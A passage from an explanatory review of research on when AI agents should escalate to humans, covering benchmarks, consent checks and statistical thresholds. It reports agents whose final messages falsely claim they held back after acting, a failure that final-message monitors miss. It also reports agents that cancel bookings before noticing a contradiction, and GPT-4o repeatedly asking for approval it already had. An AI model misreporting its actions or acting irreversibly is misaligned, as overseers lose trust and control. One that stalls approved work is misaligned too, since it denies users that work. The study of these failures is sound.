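| Distress | The customer's words and tone | A calm customer who mentions a bereavement | A desperate customer who writes politely |
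| Request for a human | Words such as "agent" or "representative" | "My estate agent told me to call" | "Is anyone actually there?" |

Missing information makes a right answer less likely, but the model's confidence signals may not show it. If a user asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a race, a model may interpret "quick" as "under 25 seconds" and write the database query with high token probabilities, because the query is correct for that reading. An irreversible action increases the harm from a mistake, $C$, and so raises the confidence threshold for acting without a person. When a decision requires a person's authority or consent, or the user asks for a person, one is needed however accurate the model is.

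### Noticing a gap and asking about it

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice that they lack information. They planted three to five "blockers" in each of 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions that leading models could mostly solve. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% were missing details, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as quick. Ambiguous requests, such as "countries in the Middle East", made up 36%, and contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that named southern ones, made up 22%.

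Each blocker had to be realistic, prevent a correct result, and have one exact resolution that the agent could neither guess nor find in the files. Conventional defaults, such as retrying three times, didn't qualify as resolutions. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model came close to 90% when given all the answers.

The agent can call a tool named `ask_human`, but a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, handles the questions instead of a person. It compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions get no answer, and a question that covers two blockers resolves only one.

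Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. The benchmark combines them as

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

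| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database questions* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| *Programming tasks* | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
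| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task, although the average task had almost four blockers. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but most of them did not address a blocker. Trinh and colleagues suggest that recall was lower on programming tasks because models can fill almost any gap with a confident guess based on general engineering habits.

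The drop in solved tasks makes the agents' judgement look worse than it is, because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it would find all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would find all four at least once 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score of 39%. The simulated human also rejected 9% of valid questions in a validation test, so even an agent that asked one good question per blocker would sometimes fail.

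Many of the gaps become visible only after work has started. Claude's recall fell from 61% to 11% when it could see the database question but could not inspect the database. Checking the request alone, before the agent starts, would therefore miss most of these cases.

Newer models do far better. By December 2026, the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and Grok 4.7 at 76.0%. These appear to be shares of tasks solved when the agent has to ask for missing information. They are close to the roughly 80% that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged in the original test with all the information supplied. Some of the rise probably comes from changes to the test, because Opus 4.6's score when it had to ask also rose, from 24% to 38%. The leaderboard has no full-information scores for the new models, so it is unknown how much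 better they would do with everything supplied.

Instructions can also change how often an agent asks, though not reliably. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran the benchmark on commercial coding agents. With added guidance and a custom tool for asking questions, OpenAI's Codex went from solving 7% of tasks to 53%, while Anthropic's Claude Code went only from 3% to 15%. Codex responded to strongly worded orders to ask, but Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from existing code. The main remaining weakness of both agents was failing to notice blockers, not phrasing questions badly.

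### Knowing when not to act

A wrong number from a database is easier to correct than a deleted record or a sent payment. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop in time, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The two tasks differ only in a single detail of the instruction, the environment or the tools.

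The main score, paired accuracy, counts a pair only if the agent handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses between the two at random scores at most 25% on average. The table averages the results of 17 models.

| Reason to stop | When the agent can see it | Average paired accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | During the work | 28% | 40% |
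| Conflicting constraints | Before starting | 33% | 69% |
| High-stakes action | Before starting | 36% | 53% |
| Ambiguous action | Before starting | 39% | 53% |
| Missing detail | Before starting | 51% | 69% |
| Risk that emerges | During the work | 55% | 74% |
| Tool failure | During the work | 56% | 76% |
| Tools unable to do the job | Before starting | 67% | 97% |

Overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. Models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but correctly stopped in only 59.1% of the tasks they should not have. They were better at noticing that a tool had failed, which usually produces an error message, than at noticing that two sources disagreed. The tests used models available by May 2026. Newer ones would probably score higher, given the progress on HiL-Bench.

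The models were no more cautious about tasks that could change something. They refused in 63% of tasks that involved actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62% of tasks that only involved reading. A hand-off rule should therefore not rely on the model to recognise a risky action. The system can instead read the type of action from the tool call. Liu and colleagues sorted the 541 tools in their environments into 246 that look things up, 119 that verify something and 176 that change something. Pausing before all 176 would be safe but tiresome, since many changes are trivial or easy to reverse. Someone still has to choose which ones need a person.

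The check also has to come before the action. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled first and noticed the contradiction afterwards. Among failures where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% came after the agent had received that reason in a tool's output. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have stopped, its final message said it had held back, although it had already acted or delivered what it should have withheld. A monitor that reads only final messages would count these runs as successes.

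A hand-off also requires more than stopping, but the benchmark scores a flat refusal the same as a useful question and doesn't test whether the case reaches someone who can resolve it.

### Authority and consent

In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose that an agent decide when to pause based on what an action requires instead of on the model's confidence. If a manager types "give Sarah a bonus", the payroll tool requires a specific employee, an amount and a reason, so the agent asks which Sarah, how much and why. If the agent can't confirm the current state of a system, it makes one limited check and hands off if that fails. If the action creates a binding commitment, the agent describes exactly what it is about to do and waits for approval. The organisation decides in advance which actions are binding, because a model can misjudge them or a user can persuade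 it to treat them as routine.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this on simulated personnel and server-management tasks. In 120 scenarios the agent lacked something it needed, and in 24 matched scenarios the user had already supplied it. They compared agents with no pause policy, agents with the policy in their instructions, and agents whose tool calls passed through an external check. Each cell below shows the share of unsafe actions blocked, followed by the share of authorised tasks completed.

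| Model | No policy | Policy in instructions | External check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 79% | 83%, 4% | 90%, 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 92% | 63%, 83% | 88%, 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 29% | 76%, 8% | 90%, 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 46% | 82%, 63% | 91%, 92% |

With the policy in its instructions, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 authorised tasks, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The external check blocked more unsafe actions for all seven models tested. The paper also reports that the check improved usability for every model, but Llama completed fewer authorised tasks with it than with either alternative. There were only 24 such tasks, so each one changes the completion rate by about four percentage points.

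*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* reports better results from instructions. Across 12 models, explicit permission to quit raised safety scores by 46% on average and lowered helpfulness by only 1%. The difference may come from the scoring, since needless requests for confirmation affect a general helpfulness score less than they affect a count of how many explicitly approved tasks the model completed.

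Checking for consent is harder than checking for an empty field. A search for words such as "yes" or "confirm" would miss "go ahead and delete the staging database as we discussed", and anyone who learned the keywords could trigger it. The external check therefore uses a separate language model, which reads the conversation but not the agent's reasoning, to judge whether the user approved the action. Even if that judgment is always right, it doesn't establish that the user had the authority to approve the action. A customer can sincerely approve their own £8,000 refund, and the system has to check a record of permissions to determine that they aren't authorised to do so.

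### Distress and requests for a person

A bank's assistant may correctly classify a case as fraud even when the customer is unable to continue the chat. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at the British bank NatWest that sorts reports into fraud, scams and disputes. A separate language-model component checks for signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to end the conversation. If it finds any, it directs the customer elsewhere, for example to a specialist team's phone line.

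This component had precision and recall above 90% in the main hand-off situations, but the test measured its response to a set of trigger phrases, and real customers may show distress in other ways. The project's larger test mainly measured how well the agent sorted about 3,000 cases, in which language models imitated customers from transcripts of old phone calls.

Precision could also be much lower in use than in testing, because most customers are not vulnerable. Suppose the test had equal numbers of vulnerable and other customers, and the component correctly flagged 90% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If 2% of real customers are vulnerable, then out of 10,000 it would correctly flag 180 and wrongly flag 980, for a precision of about 16%.

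Tone is hard to judge even after the conversation has ended. When experts and GPT-4.1 gave yes-or-no ratings to the same chats, they agreed 79–92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and likely frustration, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

Waiting for clear signs of frustration may also mean handing off too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. When the AI passed on a chat because the request exceeded its abilities, customers gave similar ratings and came back with the same problem about as often as when a person had handled the whole chat. When an algorithm passed on a chat because it had detected frustration or scepticism, the chats were longer and the results worse. Staff who stepped in on their own initiative before the algorithm did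 could partly repair the damage. Customers who become frustrated may have harder problems to begin with, so the comparison doesn't prove that earlier hand-offs would have helped them, but it is a reason to act on weaker signs, such as a customer rephrasing the same question twice.

A direct request for a human is one sign that a person is needed, but companies don't always grant it immediately. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed customer-service system in which a language model proposes a hand-off and fixed rules decide whether it happens. The rules use the software's counts of hand-off requests and clarifying questions across the conversation, so one ambiguous word doesn't end the automated chat and the model can't keep asking questions indefinitely.

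The counts can also cause missed hand-offs because they reset when the subject changes. If the rules required two requests, a customer who asked once about a payment and once about a password might never reach a person. Wu and colleagues don't publish their thresholds. In 200 test conversations, the best version handled 90.5% correctly, but this figure combines answers, clarifications and hand-offs. They had not fully labelled whether the system chose the right type of action, so the result doesn't show how many customers who needed a person got one.

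### Fixed triggers and learned judgement

The simplest way to apply all these reasons is a fixed list of triggers, such as refunds above £5,000, any deletion of customer data, or the phrase "speak to a human". Staff can read the list, predict its effects and check afterwards whether it worked. If software outside the model enforces the list, a manipulated model can't switch it off. But someone has to write every entry, which Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider manageable for a small set of tools. They expect it to become a governance problem for systems with hundreds of tools, because engineers alone can't decide who may approve what.

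A list of triggers is weakest on cases that its writers didn't foresee. Suppose an airline's policy covers cancelled flights and medical emergencies, and a passenger writes that the crew refused to board her guide dog. No trigger covers this, and the model may confidently apply the rule for passengers who miss their flight. One remedy is to let the model report that no rule fits, as "inconclusive" labels do in content moderation. Not every such case needs a person. An airline assistant can decline a question about income tax, for example. The scoring guide in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) accepts both a correct transfer and a correct statement that nothing can be done.

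A model can use learned judgement to recognise the guide-dog case without a rule for it, and training can improve that judgement. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward equal to the share of blockers found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database questions also helped with programming, and vice versa, so the model seems to have learned something more general than a list of typical gaps.

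The reward also implicitly sets how much a person's time is worth. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total. Asking a question therefore increases the reward on average if its chance of finding a new blocker is above about 15%. A busy manager might set a much higher threshold, but nobody can read this one from the trained model or adjust it there. Judgement also differs between models, as *HiL-Dynamics* found with instructions and *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found with decisions to escalate. Replacing the model can therefore change the hand-off policy unintentionally.

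*SCOPE* (2026) offers a compromise by turning a written policy into yes-or-no questions for a language model and combining the answers with ordinary code. For customer service, one question is whether the conversation warranted a hand-off, and another is whether the agent's last reply made one. The second question has precise instructions: opening a ticket for a human specialist counts as a hand-off, but giving out a phone number doesn't. Some of NatWest's hand-offs might therefore not count. Staff can inspect the questions and the code, and can correct one question without changing the others. However, the model's answer about whether a hand-off was warranted is still a judgement and needs testing.

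Many systems will need both fixed triggers and learned judgement. Fixed triggers suit approval limits, irreversible actions and explicit requests, because the organisation can define these conditions in advance and missing one is serious. Learned judgement is better for missing information, distress and unforeseen cases, which no list could cover completely. Designers also need to decide which method prevails when the two disagree. In Wu and colleagues' system, the rules can block a hand-off that the model proposes, which spares staff unnecessary work. For a payment that needs a manager's approval, the model should be able to add a hand-off but never cancel one that the rules require.

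## Setting the threshold and deciding what applies it

Once a system has an estimate of $p$, something has to compare it with a threshold. The language model can do this itself if the prompt specifies how bad an error is relative to a review, or if developers train it to. Alternatively, ordinary software outside the model can read a score and apply the threshold, so that the model only has to answer.

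| What applies the threshold | How a team changes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model, following a prompt | Rewrites the prompt | Models respond unreliably to stated costs |
| The model, after training | Trains the model again | The answer rate may barely move |
| Software outside the model | Changes a number | Needs a score that separates right from wrong |

### Asking the model to decide

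In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured the thresholds eight models used when nobody set one. The tasks came from records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers marked a comment as toxic. Each case took two turns. In the first, the model received the case with a hint about how predictable it was (for example, that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan) and predicted the decision. In the second, it was given its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

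Every model escalated less often as the accuracy in the hint rose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and took the accuracy at which it crossed 50% as the model's implicit threshold. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, whose fitted lines stay above 50% even for cases that are certain. (The line is a crude summary, since several models' escalation rates rose in places as accuracy increased.)

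The prompt gave no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself, but each implies how costly an error is relative to a review. If the reviewer is infallible, the expected-cost threshold is $1-R/C$, where $R$ is the cost of a review and $C$ is the cost of an error. GPT-5-mini therefore behaved as if an error cost about twice as much as a review. GPT-5-nano, with a threshold of 91%, behaved as if an error cost eleven times as much.

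The researchers then removed the hint. If a model escalates as often as it did at a stated accuracy of 85%, it presumably puts its own accuracy at about 85%. By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Averages can hide errors in these estimates. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but they were as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and 27 points too high on some comments.

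DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also proved that a constant bias in confidence raises costs in either direction. If a model's estimate is always $p+\mu$, a threshold of $\tau$ on the estimate acts like a threshold of $\tau-\mu$ on the true probability. When the threshold on the true probability moves, the expected cost changes at the rate

$$f(\tau)\,\big[R-C(1-\tau)\big]$$

where $f(\tau)$ is the density of cases at that probability. The bracket is negative below $1-R/C$ and positive above it, so the cost grows with distance from the best threshold. Suppose an error costs 4 and a review costs 1, which puts the best threshold at 0.75. A model that is overconfident by 0.10 will act on a case with $p=0.66$, at an expected cost of 1.36. One that is underconfident by 0.10 will escalate a case with $p=0.84$, paying 1 to avoid an expected cost of 0.64.

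Small biases do little harm, because near the best threshold deferring and not deferring have almost the same expected loss. Moving the threshold can also easily cancel a constant bias. GPT-5-mini's biases differ between tasks, so no single adjustment would fix them.

Telling the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating helped, but not enough. The researchers added a sentence stating this ratio and counted how often two of the models made the better choice under it.

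| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen almost completely ignored the costs unless it could reason about them. Even in its best condition, GPT-5-mini made the more expensive choice in about one in eight decisions, although the prompt contained every number it needed.

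A harsher test doesn't require the model to estimate anything. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models multiple-choice questions worth one point each. A model could answer or consult an expert whose accuracy, fee and waiting penalty were stated in the prompt. At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, even a correct expert answer left the model with −0.5 points or less, while its own answer would earn 0 or 1. Depending on the model, they still asked for help in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

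The expert's stated accuracy also had little effect on how often they asked for help. When help was free, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have raised the rate of asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from −4.3 to +5.6 points.

The difficulty is partly in combining the numbers. All seven models could almost always pick the larger of two numbers, but they worked out the better option from accuracies and a cost only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. Supplying both expected scores raised this to between 83.4% and 99.7%. However, information that helps a model decide whether to ask can make its own answers worse. In a separate test with real science questions, adding a table of expected scores to the prompt reduced the accuracy of three models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 points.

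The seven models were fairly small, and the researchers had switched off their reasoning. Results for GPT-5-mini suggest that reasoning would have helped. But in a wider run with 46 models, including two from OpenAI's GPT-6 series, 16 asked for help more than half the time when doing so guaranteed a loss.

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by never declining. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) told four open code models to write a program only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to reply "I don't know". One task was to check whether a number is a difference of two squares. OpenCoder wrote a program that checked for a sum of two squares instead. Rathnasuriya and Yang report the same tendency in all four models but give no rates, so this is much weaker evidence than the two experiments above.

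### Training the model to decide

Training can teach a model the cost arithmetic almost perfectly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. For example, if the hint gives an accuracy of 91% and an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the result is $0.09\times20=1.8$, so the model should escalate. With the original wording of the costs, the fine-tuned model made the lower-cost choice in 100% of test cases, including those from a film ratings task it had not been trained on.

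Without the hint, its score fell to about 84%. The model followed the same template but made up the accuracy, usually choosing a figure between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% overstates its ability, because the exact accuracy estimate hardly matters at most cost ratios. If an error counts as much as 50 reviews, the threshold is 98%, and any guess in that range leads the model to escalate, which is nearly always right. When an error counted as much as four reviews, the threshold was 75%, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

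The perfect score shows only that the model learned to use $p$ when somebody supplies it, which one line of code can also do. The model didn't learn to estimate $p$, and in most real hand-offs nobody can state the accuracy in advance.

You et al. trained models against the models' own measured confidence, so there was no hint to copy. They measured regret, the expected number of points lost by choosing the worse option. Across three small models and three training methods, regret fell by between 59% and 87%, from at least 0.100 points per question to at most 0.041.

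However, the models' decisions became less consistent. Deferring to an expert who is right 80% of the time, with a 0.1-point penalty, has the same expected score as deferring to one who is right 90% of the time, with a 0.2-point penalty, so a model should treat the two offers alike. When the researchers tested sets of three equivalent offers, the share of sets that received mixed decisions rose from 5–10% before training to 11–31% afterwards.

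Some of this rise is less worrying because a model that ignores the terms of an offer is perfectly consistent. Two control versions, trained with a fixed waiting cost or with scrambled terms, gave mixed decisions in under 1% of sets, but they had not learned a useful threshold. Still, a model that hands off only one of two equivalent cases is hard to audit. The training also didn't always carry over to new prices. When the waiting cost was higher than in training, SmolLM3-3B had higher regret than it did before it was trained.

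Training a model to abstain can also leave developers with little control over how often it answers. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared trained abstention with external thresholds. They did not study hand-offs. One of the training methods, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and an amount the developer chooses for abstaining. Raising that amount from −0.5 to 0.5 should make a model abstain much more, but in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the answer rate changed by less than five percentage points. A team that lost half its reviewers therefore couldn't rely on this kind of retraining to halve its hand-offs.

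At the same answer rate, TruthRL did make fewer errors than an external threshold on the original model. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues split the error rate among answered questions, $r$, into parts:

$$r=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate on all questions, and $c$ is the share of questions answered. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong.

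Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the system withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. If training also corrects five of those errors, the rate falls to 16%.

On average, $G_{\text{dis}}$ was 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing which answers to withhold, and its advantage came from answering better. Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and applied an external threshold to a probe's score. At matched answer rates, the error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, but the improvement came entirely from Qwen3-8B, and the other two models did slightly worse. The result shows that a team can keep an adjustable threshold without giving up much accuracy.

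### Applying the threshold outside the model

You et al. tested an external rule on 2,000 trivia questions. Eight models could answer each question or consult a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which was right about 64% of the time. The models first decided for themselves when to consult it. The researchers then kept both sets of answers fixed and replaced the models' decisions with a simple formula, under which the larger model was consulted if the smaller model's calibrated confidence was below 0.64 minus the waiting cost. Scores rose by between 0.180 and 0.273 points per question, entirely because of better choices between the same answers.

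The model's confidence on each question added nothing. A simpler rule used the model's average accuracy instead, so it chose the same action for every question at a given price. This rule gained between 0.185 and 0.276 points.

The penalties explain much of this. The test had 18 conditions, some of which deducted points for consulting and others for answering alone. If the penalty for consulting is 0.8 points or more, it is never worth consulting an expert who is right 64% of the time. If the penalty for answering alone is 0.45 points or more, consulting is always better. In seven conditions, the penalty therefore determines the better choice, whatever the model's confidence.

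In the other conditions, confidence could have helped only by separating correct answers from incorrect ones. For one model, Gemma-4-E4B, the calibrated confidence was 0.516 on every question, so it couldn't separate them. The formula also used the expert's average accuracy for every question. Trivia that a small model doesn't know is probably harder for a larger one too, so the formula would tend to overstate the benefit of asking the expert when confidence was low.

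The experiment therefore provides strong evidence for doing the cost arithmetic outside the model, but little evidence about how useful confidence scores can be. If prices determine whether to defer in most cases, one accuracy figure for each type of case may be enough. For closer decisions, the system needs a better signal and an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy, $q$, that varies with the case.

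### Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee

The expected-cost threshold requires a price for errors and a calibrated estimate of $p$. Some organisations would rather set a limit, such as that at most 5% of the answers sent out without review may be wrong. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe how to choose a threshold that meets such a limit with high probability. Their method works with any uncertainty score, even a badly calibrated one:

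1. Collect a calibration set of cases like those the system will meet. Run the finished system on them, record an uncertainty score for each answer, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Before looking at the marks, fix a list of $K$ candidate thresholds.
3. For each candidate, count the answers it would accept, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate among accepted answers.
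5. Keep the candidates whose bound is within the limit and use the one that accepts the most answers. If none qualifies, the data can't support the limit.

The fourth step is necessary because a small sample can look good by luck. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate $r$ at which a result this good or better would have only a small probability, $\gamma$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,r^{i}(1-r)^{n-i}=\gamma$$

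For a single threshold fixed beforehand, 95% confidence means setting $\gamma$ to 0.05. Suppose that threshold accepts 150 answers and none is wrong. Only the first term remains, so $(1-r)^{150}=0.05$ and $r$ is 0.0198. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted answers is at most about 2%.

If the team picks the best of $K$ thresholds, each one could look good by luck. Dividing $\gamma$ by $K$ accounts for this. The table gives the bounds at 95% confidence.

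| Accepted answers | Errors | Bound for one preset threshold | Bound when choosing among 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 150 | 3 | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Only accepted answers count towards $n$. If a threshold accepts 30% of cases, a team has to mark about 500 cases to get 150 accepted answers. A limit of one error in a thousand would require marking about 10,000 cases, even if the system made no mistakes.

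Dong and Shinnou also give a simpler formula, the Hoeffding bound:

$$\frac{k}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

For 150 accepted answers with no errors, the Hoeffding bound on the error rate is 10%, compared with 2% for the Clopper–Pearson bound, so a system using the Hoeffding bound would hand off far more cases than necessary. In a test of Qwen2.5-14B on commonsense questions with a 5% error limit, the model could answer 66% of questions using the Clopper–Pearson bound and only 45% using the Hoeffding bound.

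A limit on the error rate can also conflict with the expected-cost threshold, because it restricts the average risk across accepted answers rather than the risk of each one. Suppose a system accepts 900 answers with a 2% chance of error each and 100 with a 30% chance. The expected error rate is 4.8%, within a 5% limit. But if an error costs as much as ten reviews, accepting the 100 doubtful answers has an expected cost of 300 reviews, while reviewing them would cost 100. A team that knows what its errors and reviews cost should apply both tests.

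### What breaks the guarantee

The easiest way to lose the guarantee is to choose the threshold after seeing the errors and then report the bound as if the threshold had been fixed in advance. Dong and Shinnou's theorem requires a preset list of thresholds and the correction for its length, but their printed algorithm tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold without that correction. They justify this with fixed-sequence testing, which normally has to stop at the first threshold that fails, but their algorithm keeps going.

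Luck can affect the choice of threshold. In one of their results, for Vicuna-13B on commonsense questions with a 5% error limit, the algorithm found no acceptable threshold in 86 of 100 random splits of the data. In the 14 splits where it found one, the error rate on new questions averaged 5.5%.

A team can fix this either by correcting for the number of candidates, as in the table, or by choosing the threshold on one set of marked cases and calculating the bound on another. The second approach needs no correction but splits the marked cases between two steps. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves guarantees for both.

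Skipping the upper bound is riskier. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that keeps a running total instead. With a limit of 10%, each accepted error adds 0.9 and each accepted right answer subtracts 0.1. The method picks the loosest threshold at which the total is low enough. But the total goes up and down as the threshold loosens, so the method can pick a threshold where the total is low only by chance. The paper constructs an exact example in which the method exceeds its limit, even though all the cases are independent and come from the same source.

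Their remedy starts from a stricter threshold that separate data have shown to be safe, and lets the system loosen it only slightly. Suppose the safe threshold accepts 40% of cases with an error rate of 5%, and the error limit is 10%. With 1,000 calibration cases, one version of their formula lets the new threshold accept at most 20 more of them. This guarantee is also weaker, because it holds on average over many possible calibration sets rather than for each threshold chosen.

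Every version assumes that future cases resemble the calibration set. An updated model, a rewritten prompt or a different mix of customers can invalidate the old bound, and the calculation would not reveal this. The guarantee also covers accepted answers as a whole, so the overall error rate can be 2% while the rate on questions in Welsh is 20%, if those questions are a small share of the total.

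Grading errors cause a subtler failure. For open-ended trivia, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if a program rated its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or more. The guarantee then limits the share of answers with low similarity, which can differ from the share of wrong answers because a wrong answer can still closely resemble the reference. For example, "Start taking ibuprofen" is very similar to "Stop taking ibuprofen" but means the opposite.

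The calculation also treats cases as independent, which matters when a system checks individual claims. Goren and colleagues use a calibration set to choose a confidence level that should keep the share of wrong claims near a target. Claims from one answer often share a mistake. If a model writing a biography confuses two people with the same name, most of the claims in it will be wrong. So 150 claims from five biographies provide much less evidence than 150 claims from separate answers.

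### Thresholds that adjust during use

A system can also adjust its threshold from feedback after launch, so it doesn't have to assume that future questions will resemble the calibration set. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) does this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For each question, the method picks one of 1,000 thresholds at random, favouring those that have worked well. It then either shows the model's answer or replies "I don't know". A penalty for errors and a smaller one for abstaining determine which thresholds become more likely to be picked.

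Each rating provides information about many thresholds. If an answer with a confidence of 0.7 gets a thumbs-down, every threshold of 0.7 or lower would have shown the same answer, so the method can penalise them all. It therefore learns much faster than it would by updating only the threshold it used.

The resulting guarantee holds even if the mix of questions changes, but it applies only to the stream as a whole and allows the error rate to exceed the target somewhat. In one test, GPT-5.4 answered 60,000 questions from an easier and a harder dataset, with a target error rate of 10%. The error rate was 7.0% when 20% of the questions came from the harder set and 13.8% when 80% did. The higher rate is consistent with the theorem because, with 60,000 questions and 1,000 thresholds, the bound allows an excess of about five percentage points at 95% confidence, or more if the system abstains often.

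The ratings in this test came from a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, not from users. The model was given the correct answers, and its ratings agreed with those of human annotators about 92% of the time. Real users often don't rate answers, and someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer may give a thumbs-up to a fluent but wrong answer.

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite gap in feedback, where the system learns whether support would have helped only when the agent asks for it. Support can be a person's advice or the result of a database query, for example. The aim is to ask as rarely as possible while limiting missed support, the share of cases where support would have helped but the agent worked alone.

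They prove that the best rule is to ask for support when the probability that it would improve the output is above a threshold. This probability differs from the chance that the agent is wrong, because the support may fail too.

Their system estimates the probability with a score and always asks when the score is at or above the threshold. Below it, the system still asks at random with a small probability, $\mu$, to find out what it is missing. After a request that turns out to help, it changes the threshold $\lambda$ as follows:

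$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda-\frac{\eta}{\pi}\big[(1-\pi)\cdot\mathbf{1}\{s<\lambda\}-\alpha\big]$$

Here $s$ is the score, $\pi$ is the probability with which the system asked (1 or $\mu$), $\alpha$ is the target rate of missed support, and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.2. If a random check shows that support would have helped, the threshold falls by $7\eta$. If a routine request helps, the threshold rises by $0.2\eta$. The fall is much larger because each miss that a random check finds represents about ten cases below the threshold where support would have helped.

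The guarantee requires no assumptions about the cases, but it takes effect very slowly. With $\mu$ at 0.1 and 95% confidence, it limits the error to about five percentage points above its target only after about 140,000 cases in which support would have helped. In the experiments, the error settled near its target much sooner.

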